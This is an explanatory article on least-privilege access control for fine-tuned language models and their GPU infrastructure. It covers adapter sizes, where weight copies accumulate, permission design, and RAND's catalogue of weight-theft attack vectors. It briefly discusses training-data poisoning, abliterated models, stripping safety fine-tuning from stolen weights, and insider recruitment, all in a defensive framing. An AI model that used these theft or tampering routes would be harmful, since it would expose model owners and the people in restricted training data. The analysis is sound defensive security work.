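# Least-privilege access control for fine-tuned AI models and the GPUs that run them

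## Model weights, fine-tuned variants and the hardware that runs them

Least-privilege access control for AI models means giving each principal (a person, a service account or an AI agent) only the permissions over a model that its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The rule is much older than AI, but applying it to a language model takes some care because the model is a set of very large files when stored and a program running across several specialised chips when in use. Permission to use the model can therefore be quite different from permission to copy it.

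Those files mostly contain the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture (the plan for combining them) together determine what the model does. In its study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief would want them because producing them takes data, engineering and a great deal of computing. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for running a finished model. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the architecture, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, because more engineers have to know it and an attacker might infer it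 from the structure of the weights.

### From parameter count to gigabytes

A model's size on disk is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Most models now use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. Hugging Face's guide *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* gives the same rule as 2 GB per billion weights, or 4 GB at 32 bits. For OctoCoder, which has about 15.5 billion weights, the rule predicts 31 GB, and the guide's measured peak memory use was 29 GB. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether a gigabyte is counted in steps of 1,000 or 1,024.

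Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. It reduced OctoCoder to about 15 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits, while the model's answers to a test prompt barely changed. By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-parameter model would take up roughly 70 GB at 8 bits or 35 GB at 4 bits, so a thief willing to accept a slightly degraded copy doesn't need to move the full 140 GB stored at 16 bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts today's leading models at upwards of a trillion parameters, which means 2 terabytes or more at 16 bits.

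These sizes determine what hardware a model needs. A GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, works fastest on numbers in its own memory. The H100 GPUs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its open Llama 3 models, have 80 GB each, too little for a 140 GB model. Meta's servers hold eight such GPUs with fast links between them, 640 GB in all, and software can split every weight matrix across all eight so that each holds 17.5 GB of the model. NVIDIA's *Accelerate Large-Scale LLM Inference and KV Cache Offload with CPU-GPU Memory Sharing* describes letting a GPU also use the memory attached to the server's ordinary processor, the CPU. In its example, loading Llama 3 70B onto a single GPU with 96 GB fails with an out-of-memory error, so the GPU borrows from the CPU's 480 GB. Part of the model is then in CPU memory, where different software can reach it.

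Besides its weights, a model that is answering a user holds other sensitive data in its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results computed from the user's text. NVIDIA puts the cache at about 40 GB for one user with a 128,000-token document. Accelerated compute consists of the GPUs, the servers and networks around them, and the scheduling software that allocates them to users. Anyone with enough control over this infrastructure can access both the model and what people type into it.

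### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Suppose a government agency wants a model that can summarise and cross-check its case files. Only certain staff may read the files, and the agency prefers not to send them to an outside company. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, the base model, and trains it further on the files to produce a fine-tuned variant, which it serves from a GPU cluster shared with other departments. Assume the base model has the published dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which are 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Each layer then includes some matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 weights.

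Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a second 140 GB file. It also needs far more memory than running the model. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps running figures for each weight, often at 4 bytes each. Two figures per weight at that size add 560 GB. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

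Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, now the leading method for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. They hypothesized that the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. Training keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns only the thin matrices, B and A, so for an input x the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

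An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so each has 131,072 weights. Together they have 262,144, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix.

Each layer of Llama 3 70B has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. Two of the attention matrices are square, with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs. The other two turn 8,192 inputs into 1,024 outputs (8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026)). The feed-forward matrices connect 8,192 numbers with 28,672. A rank-16 adapter needs 16 numbers for every input and every output of each matrix. That comes to 2,588,672 numbers per layer and about 207 million over 80 layers. At 2 bytes each, the agency's adapter takes up 0.41 GB.

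An adapter's size depends on its rank and on how many matrices it covers. At rank 256, the same adapter would take 6.6 GB. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 for GPT-3 and adapted only two matrices per layer, which cut the checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred variants then took 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

Despite the adapter's small size, Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, provided the adapter covered the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention ones. LoRA fell behind once the dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% on a task of classifying prompts for safety, over 15 training runs per method, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.0 points for the difference. But both methods worked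 best at a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each training step) that the experimenters had fixed in advance. Using the fixed rate lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so poor tuning may well explain most of the gap.

An adapter will probably learn nearly everything from the agency's modest set of case files that full fine-tuning would. This makes the engineers' work easier but the security staff's work harder, because everything that distinguishes the agency's model from a free download fits in 0.4 GB.

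Merging doesn't change this. The agency could add BA to W and store the sum as an ordinary 140 GB model, which runs exactly as fast as the base. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged matrix gives W back. By the same arithmetic, anyone with the merged model and the public base can subtract the base to recover BA, apart from rounding. The same subtraction recovers all the weight changes in a fully fine-tuned variant.

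### Where the copies are

By the time the agency's staff type their first question, its adapter exists in many places. Before the adapter is even created, engineers export case files from the records system and save them as a training set, so readable case text is already outside the system that controlled who could see it.

Training then saves copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, to limit the work lost when hardware fails. Meta's engineers counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone while training Llama 3, and they wanted more frequent checkpoints to lose less work each time. The agency's checkpoints hold the adapter and the optimiser's figures for it, and each takes up about 2 GB, compared with roughly 700 GB for a full fine-tune. When a run ends, someone picks the best checkpoint and puts it in the registry, the catalogue of versions that staff may deploy. The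 registry normally keeps older versions in case a new one has problems.

Serving creates more copies of the weights. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes server software that fetches an adapter from storage when the first request for it arrives, then moves it between GPU memory, CPU memory and disk as space runs short. In that demonstration, one A100 GPU served 25 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a design that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine. Sharing hardware this way saves money, but on a shared cluster it can put the agency's adapter in the same GPU memory as other departments' adapters, under one program that can read them all.

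Staff use the model through a serving endpoint, a network address that receives prompts and returns answers. Weights don't need to pass through it, but its logs collect prompts and answers, which will quote case files. A crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved to disk for debugging, can also contain weights. Backups copy whatever is in the stores they cover and are often kept longer than the originals.

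| Place | Base model | Adapter | Case text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | No | No | Yes, in full |
| GPU memory during training | 140 GB | 0.4 GB, plus optimiser figures | Yes, a batch at a time |
| Checkpoint storage | Not needed, as the base doesn't change | About 2 GB per save | Not as readable text |
| Registry | 140 GB | 0.4 GB per version | Not as readable text |
| Disk and CPU memory of each serving machine | Up to 140 GB in each | Up to 0.4 GB in each | Possibly, if the cache spills over |
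| GPU memory of each serving machine | 140 GB | 0.4 GB | Yes, in the key-value cache |
| Serving endpoint | No | No | Yes, in prompts and answers |
| Logs | Only in crash dumps | Only in crash dumps | Yes |
| Backups | If they cover the registry | If they cover the registry or checkpoints | If they cover the logs or training set |

Ten checkpoints from a training run, one registry version and three cached copies on each of four serving machines would make 23 copies of the adapter, before any backups. Laptops can add more, since a 0.4 GB file is small enough to end up in a downloads folder, though an engineer is unlikely to take 140 GB home by accident. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, and encrypting them in storage and in transit.

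Four standard terms help describe what should happen at each of these places. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. For example, the registry might check that the program requesting the adapter is the agency's serving software. NIST's *Glossary* on digital identity defines authorisation as the decision to grant access. The registry may let that program load the adapter but not upload a new one. Confidentiality, in NIST's entry on *confidentiality*, means preserving authorised restrictions on who can access information and to whom it is disclosed. The agency loses it if an outsider obtains the adapter. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification, according to a definition that InterPARES Trust reproduces in its terminology database. The agency loses integrity if someone replaces the adapter with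 their own.

### Closed weights, open weights and private variants

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and customers send prompts to machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of a closed-weight model and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example of an open-weight one.

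RAND holds that securing specific copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has released it publicly. That seems right about secrecy, so the agency doesn't need to worry about who reads its 140 GB base. It still needs to know whether its copy is genuine. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose owner has removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Altered versions of well-known models circulate widely, and someone could download one by mistake or later replace the genuine copy with one.

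RAND's point doesn't apply to the adapter, which is unpublished. The adapter was trained on restricted files and may reveal something about them. If anything, the open base model makes theft of the adapter more serious, because the thief can download the other 140 GB for free and run the complete system the same day. Someone who stole an adapter for a closed model would still lack the base model. RAND also assumes that weights are large, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, but the adapter is only 0.4 GB, so its size offers very little protection.

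How much this matters depends on the training data and on what the variant is for. If the agency had tuned the same base on published court rulings, a leak would do it little harm, since anyone could repeat the work. It would still want to know that nobody had changed the adapter its staff relied on.

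## Least privilege: who may read, run, change and release a model

The usual statement of least privilege comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who worked on Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. Their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, expanded a 1974 paper in which Saltzer listed five design principles behind Multics' security. They asked that every program and every user work with the fewest privileges needed to do the job. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives permissions, which makes it "the unit of accountability". If three engineers share one account, the account is the principal, and the records can't show which of them copied a file.

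The rule has changed little since. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, with minor additions in August 2025) includes it in a catalogue of safeguards. As worded in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, the rule limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their assigned tasks require. Processes need as much attention as people here, because training jobs and serving programs have to read the weights and hardly any people do.

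Permissions should match a person's current task. An engineer who moves from training models to testing them should lose her training permissions that day, even though she is still just as trustworthy.

### Need-to-know, separation of duties and zero trust

Security staff use several other rules alongside least privilege, and a system can satisfy one while breaking another.

Need-to-know governs who may see information. If everyone who can open the agency's training set works on those cases and has to read them, their access satisfies need-to-know. But it violates least privilege if the storage system also lets them overwrite the files, because they only need to read them.

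Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people. According to STIG Viewer, it is meant to reduce the risk of someone acting alone to abuse permissions they legitimately hold. Suppose the agency's only machine-learning engineer trains, approves and releases the adapter. Her job requires all three permissions, so the arrangement satisfies least privilege, but it violates separation of duties because she could release a harmful adapter without anyone else checking it.

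Zero trust concerns when and where a system checks permissions. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* defines it as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions on each request, assuming an attacker is already inside the network. NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed a single checkpoint is trusted. Suppose the agency's registry allows the serving program's account to load one adapter and nothing else, but accepts any machine inside the agency's network that gives the account's name. The account has only the permission it needs, as least privilege requires, but an intruder on any office computer can still fetch the adapter because the registry violates zero trust by relying on the machine's location and a name.

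NIST's definition of zero trust includes least privilege, so a system that checked every engineer's identity and laptop at every request but let all of them do everything wouldn't qualify.

### Ten permissions over one model

"Access to the model" can mean at least ten different permissions, and most of them also grant something that isn't clear from the permission's name.

| Permission | What the holder can do | What tends to come with it |
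|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Send prompts and read answers | Pieces of the training data, if the model repeats them |
| See token probabilities | Read the model's score for each possible next token | More information about the parameters in every answer |
| Read the weights | Copy the files | Every use of the copy, on the holder's own hardware |
| Start a fine-tuning job | Produce a new variant | Indirect access to any data the job can read |
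| Choose the training data | Decide what the variant learns | Influence over each later job that uses the same data |
| Attach an adapter | Change what the served model does | Sometimes, the ability to run code on the server |
| Edit the system prompt | Change the standing instructions placed before each conversation | Influence over every user's answers |
| Deploy | Put a version into service | A copy of the weights, if the holder picks the destination |
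| Delete | Remove a version | The power to prevent a return to an older version |
| Grant access | Give permissions to others | Every permission the holder can give |

Permission to read the weights gives a person more additional abilities than any other permission. The agency's base model is free to download, so anyone who copies the adapter can query the complete model without leaving a log entry, see every token probability, train it further and write a new system prompt. To change the model that the agency's staff use, an attacker instead needs permission to write to the registry or to the serving machines. Someone with only write permission could replace an adapter they have never read.

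Some pairs of permissions together give access that neither gives alone. An engineer who can't open the case files can still learn some of what they contain if she can start a training job on them and query the resulting model, though some of its answers may be wrong.

Software can also turn permission to write files into permission to deploy an adapter or run code. Some serving programs, such as the one the LoRA Land demonstration used, fetch an adapter from storage when a request calls for it, so anyone who can write to the storage folder can attach an adapter, regardless of the official deployment policy. The AWS guide *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* strongly recommends the Safetensors format for imported models because it stores only numbers. The older Pickle format can store arbitrary Python objects, and loading an untrusted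 Pickle file can run an attacker's code.

Saltzer and Schroeder used "propagation" to mean one principal passing access to another. An administrator who can grant read access to the weights can usually grant it to herself, so a complete list of people who can read the weights includes her. It also includes anyone with administrator rights on the GPU machines that hold them.

### Roles and attributes

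Role-based access control grants the same permissions to everyone who holds a role, such as "fine-tuning engineer". Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the requester, the item and the circumstances. A rule might let an engineer start a job if her project matches the label on the dataset, her laptop belongs to the agency and her approval hasn't expired. NIST lists the state of the device, the time and the requester's location among the facts that a zero-trust system could consider. RAND recommends role-based and privilege-based restrictions to protect model weights from theft and manipulation, though its table of controls doesn't include an estimate of how much protection they give.

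Say the agency has 12 case teams, each with its own variant that the other teams mustn't use. With six roles for each variant, the agency would need 72 roles, and someone would have to update them whenever a person changed teams. With attributes, six rules could cover all 12 teams by comparing the team on a person's record with the team on the variant's label.

The labels then become a weak point. Anyone who can relabel a dataset from one team to another can in effect grant access to it, so permission to edit labels is as sensitive as permission to grant access. Auditing is also harder than with roles, where an auditor can print a list of who may load a given adapter. With attributes, the answer depends on the circumstances of each request, so the auditor has to test the rule against every person and device.

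A mixture of roles and attributes is probably best for the agency. Roles would match the kind of work someone does, and attributes would restrict each role to one team and a limited time. Six roles are few enough to check by hand, and the only attributes to maintain are team and expiry date.

### The agency's permission table

The table below lists the access each principal in the agency's project needs for its task. The expiry times are examples based on roughly how long each task should take.

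| Principal | Over the model | Over data and logs | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curator | None | Read the team's case files; write the training set | When the training set is final, or after 30 days |
| Fine-tuning engineer | Start jobs using the approved base model and final training set; query the result in a test area, with token probabilities | Read the job's metrics | 8 hours per session; 90 days for the role |
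| Training job | Read the base model; write checkpoints and the adapter | Read the final training set | When the job ends, or after 24 hours |
| Serving process | Read the base model, one approved adapter and the system prompt | Add to the logs, but not read them | 1 hour, with automatic renewal until the version retires |
| Application user | Query, without token probabilities | Read their own conversations | 8 hours per session; role ends on leaving the case team |
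| Auditor | None | Read access records and redacted logs | 14 days per audit |

The engineer's row doesn't include permission to open the case files, but she can query a model trained on them and may learn what they contain. The agency should therefore choose an engineer who is cleared to read the files. Application users need the same clearance because they can query the model too.

Splitting the curator's job from the engineer's stops the engineer from training on files of her own choosing, but the curator can still slip harmful examples into the training set. The split may even make this easier, because the engineer can no longer look through the data and notice them. The agency would have to replace that informal check with a deliberate one, such as having a second cleared person read a sample of the training set before it becomes final.

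Nobody in the table can attach an adapter to the live service, edit the system prompt, deploy, delete or grant access. An automated release program could do the first three, with permissions that expire an hour after two people approve a release. A clean-up program could delete old checkpoints but have no access to the registry. An access administrator would grant permissions but, under the separation-of-duties control in NIST's catalogue, wouldn't also run the audit.

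### How Amazon Bedrock expresses these permissions

Amazon Bedrock lets customers use and fine-tune models on Amazon's machines. The agency prefers to keep its case files away from outside companies, so it wouldn't use Bedrock, but the service's published rules are a good example of a permission table that a computer can enforce.

Bedrock runs a job under a service role, a set of permissions that the customer creates and Bedrock takes on for the length of the job. In the example from AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, a trust policy lets only the Bedrock service use the role, and only for a fine-tuning job in the customer's own account. A separate storage policy lets the job list and read the training and validation data, but not write to the training data. The job may also write to a third location for its output metrics.

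AWS's *Model customization access and security* describes a condition for narrowing the role to one folder, but the condition limits only which files the job can list. The example policy still lets the job read any file in the storage location by name. A customer with several projects in one location would have to narrow the read permission as well.

In AWS's example, network rules also block any request for the training data that doesn't arrive through a particular private connection. Someone who steals the role's credentials therefore can't use them to get the data from a computer elsewhere.

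The finished model sits in storage that AWS controls, so the customer has no weight file to download. The customer can encrypt the model with a key it manages, and the rules on that key determine who may run the model. In AWS's example, the training role can create encryption keys for the model's files and pass limited use of the main key to Bedrock, while the role used to run the model can only decrypt. Both roles can use the key only through Bedrock in one region. AWS recommends a different key for the training data, so that permission to run a model doesn't include permission to read that data. After the training job ends, the customer can revoke the permissions it granted to the training role.

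Permission to run a model is therefore separate from permission to read its weights, a separation that is hard to arrange when staff administer their own servers. In exchange, the customer has to trust AWS with the weights. Copying a model to another region requires its own permission, and if the model is encrypted, the person copying it also needs permission to decrypt it.

Customers can restrict use to named models in two ways. A policy on a single role can allow just one model. A service control policy, which limits what everyone in an account can do, can deny every model except those on a list. AWS's example permits only models from Amazon and Anthropic, so a customer using it would also have to list its own fine-tuned variant. A policy that forbids particular models is easier to write, but AWS warns that it needs regular review as new models and commands appear. A service control policy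 doesn't cover callers from outside the account, so the customer needs a rule on the network connection for them.

In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher, so the training role may need permission to query the teacher. A customer who reuses that role for ordinary fine-tuning would give the job a permission it doesn't need.

Bedrock can also let a role use a system prompt without being able to edit it. A customer can set up a Bedrock agent with fixed instructions and content filters, then allow the role to reach the model only through that agent. AWS points out that this works only if the customer also limits who can edit the agent. AWS's example of an account-wide rule for content filters has a similar gap, because it requires every direct query to use a filter but doesn't specify which one. AWS left the rule broad so that it can apply across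 many accounts, and expects narrower rules within each one. Without them, a person who can create filters could satisfy the rule with one that blocks almost nothing.

AWS recommends at least three roles for logs of prompts and answers. People in the first can read redacted logs. Those in the second can read the originals, which requires one extra permission, called "Unmask". Those in the third manage the redaction rules but can't decrypt the logs. This suits the agency's auditor, who could hold the first role and apply for the second during a specific investigation. If someone in the third role deletes the rules, someone with only the first can read new entries in full. Bypassing redaction this way takes two people, or one person who has obtained the first and third roles.

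### The confused deputy

A program can hold exactly the permissions its work requires and still do something that nobody authorised. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

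The compiler legitimately needed its own permission to save statistics and the user's permission to save the debugging output, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one it was using for a given file. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it served two masters and had no way to keep their authority separate.

His preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. Someone without permission to write to the billing file would have no ticket for it. Tymshare had first tried letting the compiler specify which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

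Cloud services have the same problem on a larger scale. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of a storage location that accepts activity records from AWS's logging service. If the owner's policy lets the service write there without further conditions, a stranger who knows the location's name can configure the service to send records there from another account, because the policy checks only which service is writing and not which customer instructed it. The owner can prevent this by adding a condition that restricts which account the service may act for. The trust policy for Bedrock's fine-tuning jobs includes such a condition.

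AWS describes another version that involves outside contractors. If a contractor monitors many customers' accounts, one customer could give it the name of another's role and get it to act on that other customer's account. To prevent this, the contractor assigns each customer a unique identifier and sends it with every request to use a role for that customer. The role rejects requests with the wrong identifier. Customers don't choose their identifiers, so an impostor can't supply someone else's.

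Conditions on the account won't protect the agency from its own staff, because their requests come from the right account. If the training job can read every team's case files and the engineer chooses which folder it uses, she can enter another team's folder, let the job read files that she can't, and then question the resulting model. Limiting each job's access to one folder prevents this. A shared serving program is harder to restrict because it must load every department's adapters. If a user in another department requests the agency's adapter by name, the program will load it unless it checks that user's permissions as well as its own. Running a separate serving program for each department would avoid the problem, but each one would need its own 140 GB copy of the base model in GPU memory.

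Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, since a training job that can read only one folder can't leak the others. But the job can still be tricked into misusing the access it has. To prevent that, a program acting for someone has to carry that person's authority along with the request.

### Whether fine-tuning deserves special treatment

One argument for treating fine-tuning as a privileged operation is that its effects last. Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, a fine-tuned model stays in storage after the engineer logs off and may answer thousands of people. On Bedrock, for example, the finished model remains available to any role the customer allows to use it.

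Many other changes also outlast the session. An edited system prompt affects every later conversation, a deleted version stays deleted, and a grant of access lasts until somebody revokes it. A training job affects nobody until someone deploys the result, so an engineer who can train variants in a test area but not release them has less power over users than a colleague who can edit the live system prompt. A deployed variant is also usually easy to withdraw if the registry still holds the previous version.

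A better reason for caution is that people can't review the result by reading it. A manager can compare two system prompts line by line and spot an added instruction, but she would learn nothing from reading the roughly 207 million numbers in the agency's rank-16 adapter. She has to test the model's behaviour, and the tests might not include the prompt that triggers a harmful answer. AWS lists the poisoning of training data among the risks of customising models.

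Fine-tuning can also carry information from restricted files into the adapter. Withdrawing the adapter corrects the service's behaviour but does not remove copies that someone has already taken.

These reasons justify strict control over which data a job reads and who can release the result, but not over every training run. The agency could let engineers fine-tune freely on published court rulings in a test area, and require approval only for jobs that use case files or whose output is meant for live use.

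### When narrow permissions get in the way

Researchers often don't know in advance what they will need. Finding a good learning rate, for example, can take several training runs. An engineer who had to get approval for every run might stop after three and release a worse model. More likely, she and her colleagues would ask for permanent exemptions.

Hardy saw something similar with file permissions. Each new clause that let programs open more files created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke working programs. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors". His account makes the worry about exceptions credible, but it concerns one company's operating system and doesn't measure lost time, so it can't show how much strict permissions slow down AI research. AWS describes a milder form of the problem,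 in which a program switches to a new model but keeps its permissions for the old one, or someone widens its permissions to cover all models.

The standard response is to make access temporary and require approval. An engineer requests a permission and gives a reason, and another person approves it. The permission expires automatically, so it does much less harm than an exception that stays in place because everybody forgot about it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary covers part of this under "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether they need it.

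This is tolerable only if each approval covers a sensible amount of work. A manager who gets 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the agency might approve a week of training runs on one base model and one dataset, with a limit on GPU hours, and let the engineer choose the learning rates. Someone also has to be available to approve urgent requests. The training job should have its own credentials that last until it finishes, or a 20-hour run will fail when the engineer's 8-hour session ends. Periodic reviews can catch permissions that nobody uses, but AWS cautions that some of these are meant for emergencies and recovery, so they may still be needed.

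Expiry works well for permissions to run or change a model, because the holder loses the ability when the time is up. It works badly for permission to read the weights, because the holder can copy them during a session and keep the copy after it ends. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the agency's 0.41 GB adapter takes a little over three seconds to copy and the 140 GB base model takes about 19 minutes, so an 8-hour session is more than long enough for either.

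## Theft of model weights

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of the files that hold a model's weights. The owner keeps the originals and the service runs as before, so nothing goes missing to prompt an investigation. An attacker can also work out some of a model's parameters from its answers alone, but this attack needs different permissions and calls for different defences.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

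A thief can run a stolen copy of the agency's model on other machines, where the agency can't check logs or close accounts. RAND considers it entirely feasible to abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring". In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a thief can also remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The agency can't undo the theft as it could by replacing a stolen password, because it has no way to recall the thief's copy.

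The thief still needs the architecture and some hardware. Neither is much of an obstacle with the agency's variant, because the base model's architecture is public and the model takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. A closed model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits. It would need at least 25 such GPUs to hold the weights, plus more memory for users' key-value caches.

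A stolen model also goes out of date, because the thief gets no later versions and little of the know-how for training a better one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect that know-how, reports that the computing a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, training an equally good model two years after a theft would take an eighth of the computing. This does little to reduce the harm to the agency, because the sensitive part of its adapter is whatever it reveals about the case files, and better training methods don't make that information any easier to get elsewhere.

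### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The usual list of threats to weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from phishing to military takeover. They included most vectors because they found evidence that someone had used them successfully on a real system. They added others if several experts vouched for non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

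The list covers only theft. It leaves out training data poisoning, for example, so an organisation that defended against all 38 vectors could still run a model that someone had tampered with.

The study then estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, labelled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations.

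| Class | Type of operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| OC3 | Organised crime and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Operations that the top countries can each run more than 100 times a year |
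| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most |

Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees are in the same class of attacker because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

Each score estimates, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to copy them. The chance of a successful attack is therefore higher than the score for an organisation that faces fifty attempts a year, and lower for one with strong defences. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND took a rough centre of their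 opinions rather than a mathematical average. The scores are probably more useful for ranking threats than for calculating probabilities.

Eight of the vectors scored 1 for the first three classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so they matter mainly to organisations that expect attacks by states. Others are cheap. RAND cites a $400-a-month phishing service that can defeat multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs $180. Zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million each.

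The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. They held similar views on ordinary hacking and on weaker attackers. They disagreed about which attackers have many zero-days and about side channels, which are signals such as power use or sound that reveal what a chip is doing. On attacks specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software, most agreed only that feasibility was very uncertain.

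Even a loyal insider can be dangerous. RAND notes that a spy can hide who he works for and choose a story to suit the employee, so he might tell someone who thinks AI is progressing too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five classes and listed 44 ways to steal training know-how. They found that their participants rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class. They consider weights easier to protect, because an organisation can keep weights on a few secured servers but can't do the same with what its researchers remember.

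Nearly all the real attacks that RAND cites were on targets such as customer records, passwords and personnel files, not model weights. These attacks are good evidence that the methods work, but not that anyone has used them to steal weights.

### Which attacks least privilege stops

The table below shows roughly whether narrower permissions would help against each of the nine categories of attack, with the AI-specific category split in two.

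| Category | Vectors | Effect of least privilege | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Stops most | Forgotten copies and over-wide settings are themselves unnecessary access |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Limits damage | The code has only the permissions of the program it runs in |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Limits damage | The attacker can do only what the account's owner could |
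| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Limits damage | A supplier's staff and software reach only what the customer allows |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Limits damage | Fewer employees have anything worth stealing |
| AI-specific attacks that run code | 3 | Limits damage | As for other unauthorised code |
| AI-specific attacks that use the model's answers | 2 | Little | Users need to query the model |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Little or none | The attacker can get around the rules or rewrite them |
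| Side channels, wiretaps and crossing into isolated networks | 3 | Little or none | The attacker often doesn't need an account |
| Physical access | 7 | Little or none | Someone holding the machine can avoid its software |

By this count, least privilege can stop about three of the 38 vectors, limits the damage from 19 and does little about 16. Some vectors don't fit their row. For example, a thief who steals an engineer's laptop from her home gets no weights if she was never able to copy them onto it. The count also treats phishing, which is extremely common, the same as an armed break-in, so it probably understates how useful least privilege is on an ordinary day.

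According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token covered more data than intended. A token limited to the files that staff meant to share would have prevented this. Leftover checkpoints pose a similar risk for the agency. A clean-up program can delete them after training so that a thief can't find them in a forgotten folder.

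Narrow permissions can limit the damage from a break-in. Attackers stole data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target by breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and using its access to Target's network. Narrower access for the contractor could have left them with little to take, though it wouldn't have prevented the first break-in. Under the agency's permission table, someone who phishes the fine-tuning engineer gets an 8-hour session in which they can start approved jobs and query the results. They can still do harm in that session, but they can't copy the adapter that staff use.

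Permissions did not stop an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service that RAND calls Storm-0558. The attackers obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge authentication tokens, so they could pass as legitimate users at dozens of organisations and use those users' permissions, however narrow. LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in GPU memory, possibly including weights. On a vulnerable shared cluster, another department's program could have read parts of the agency's adapter without permission to access it.

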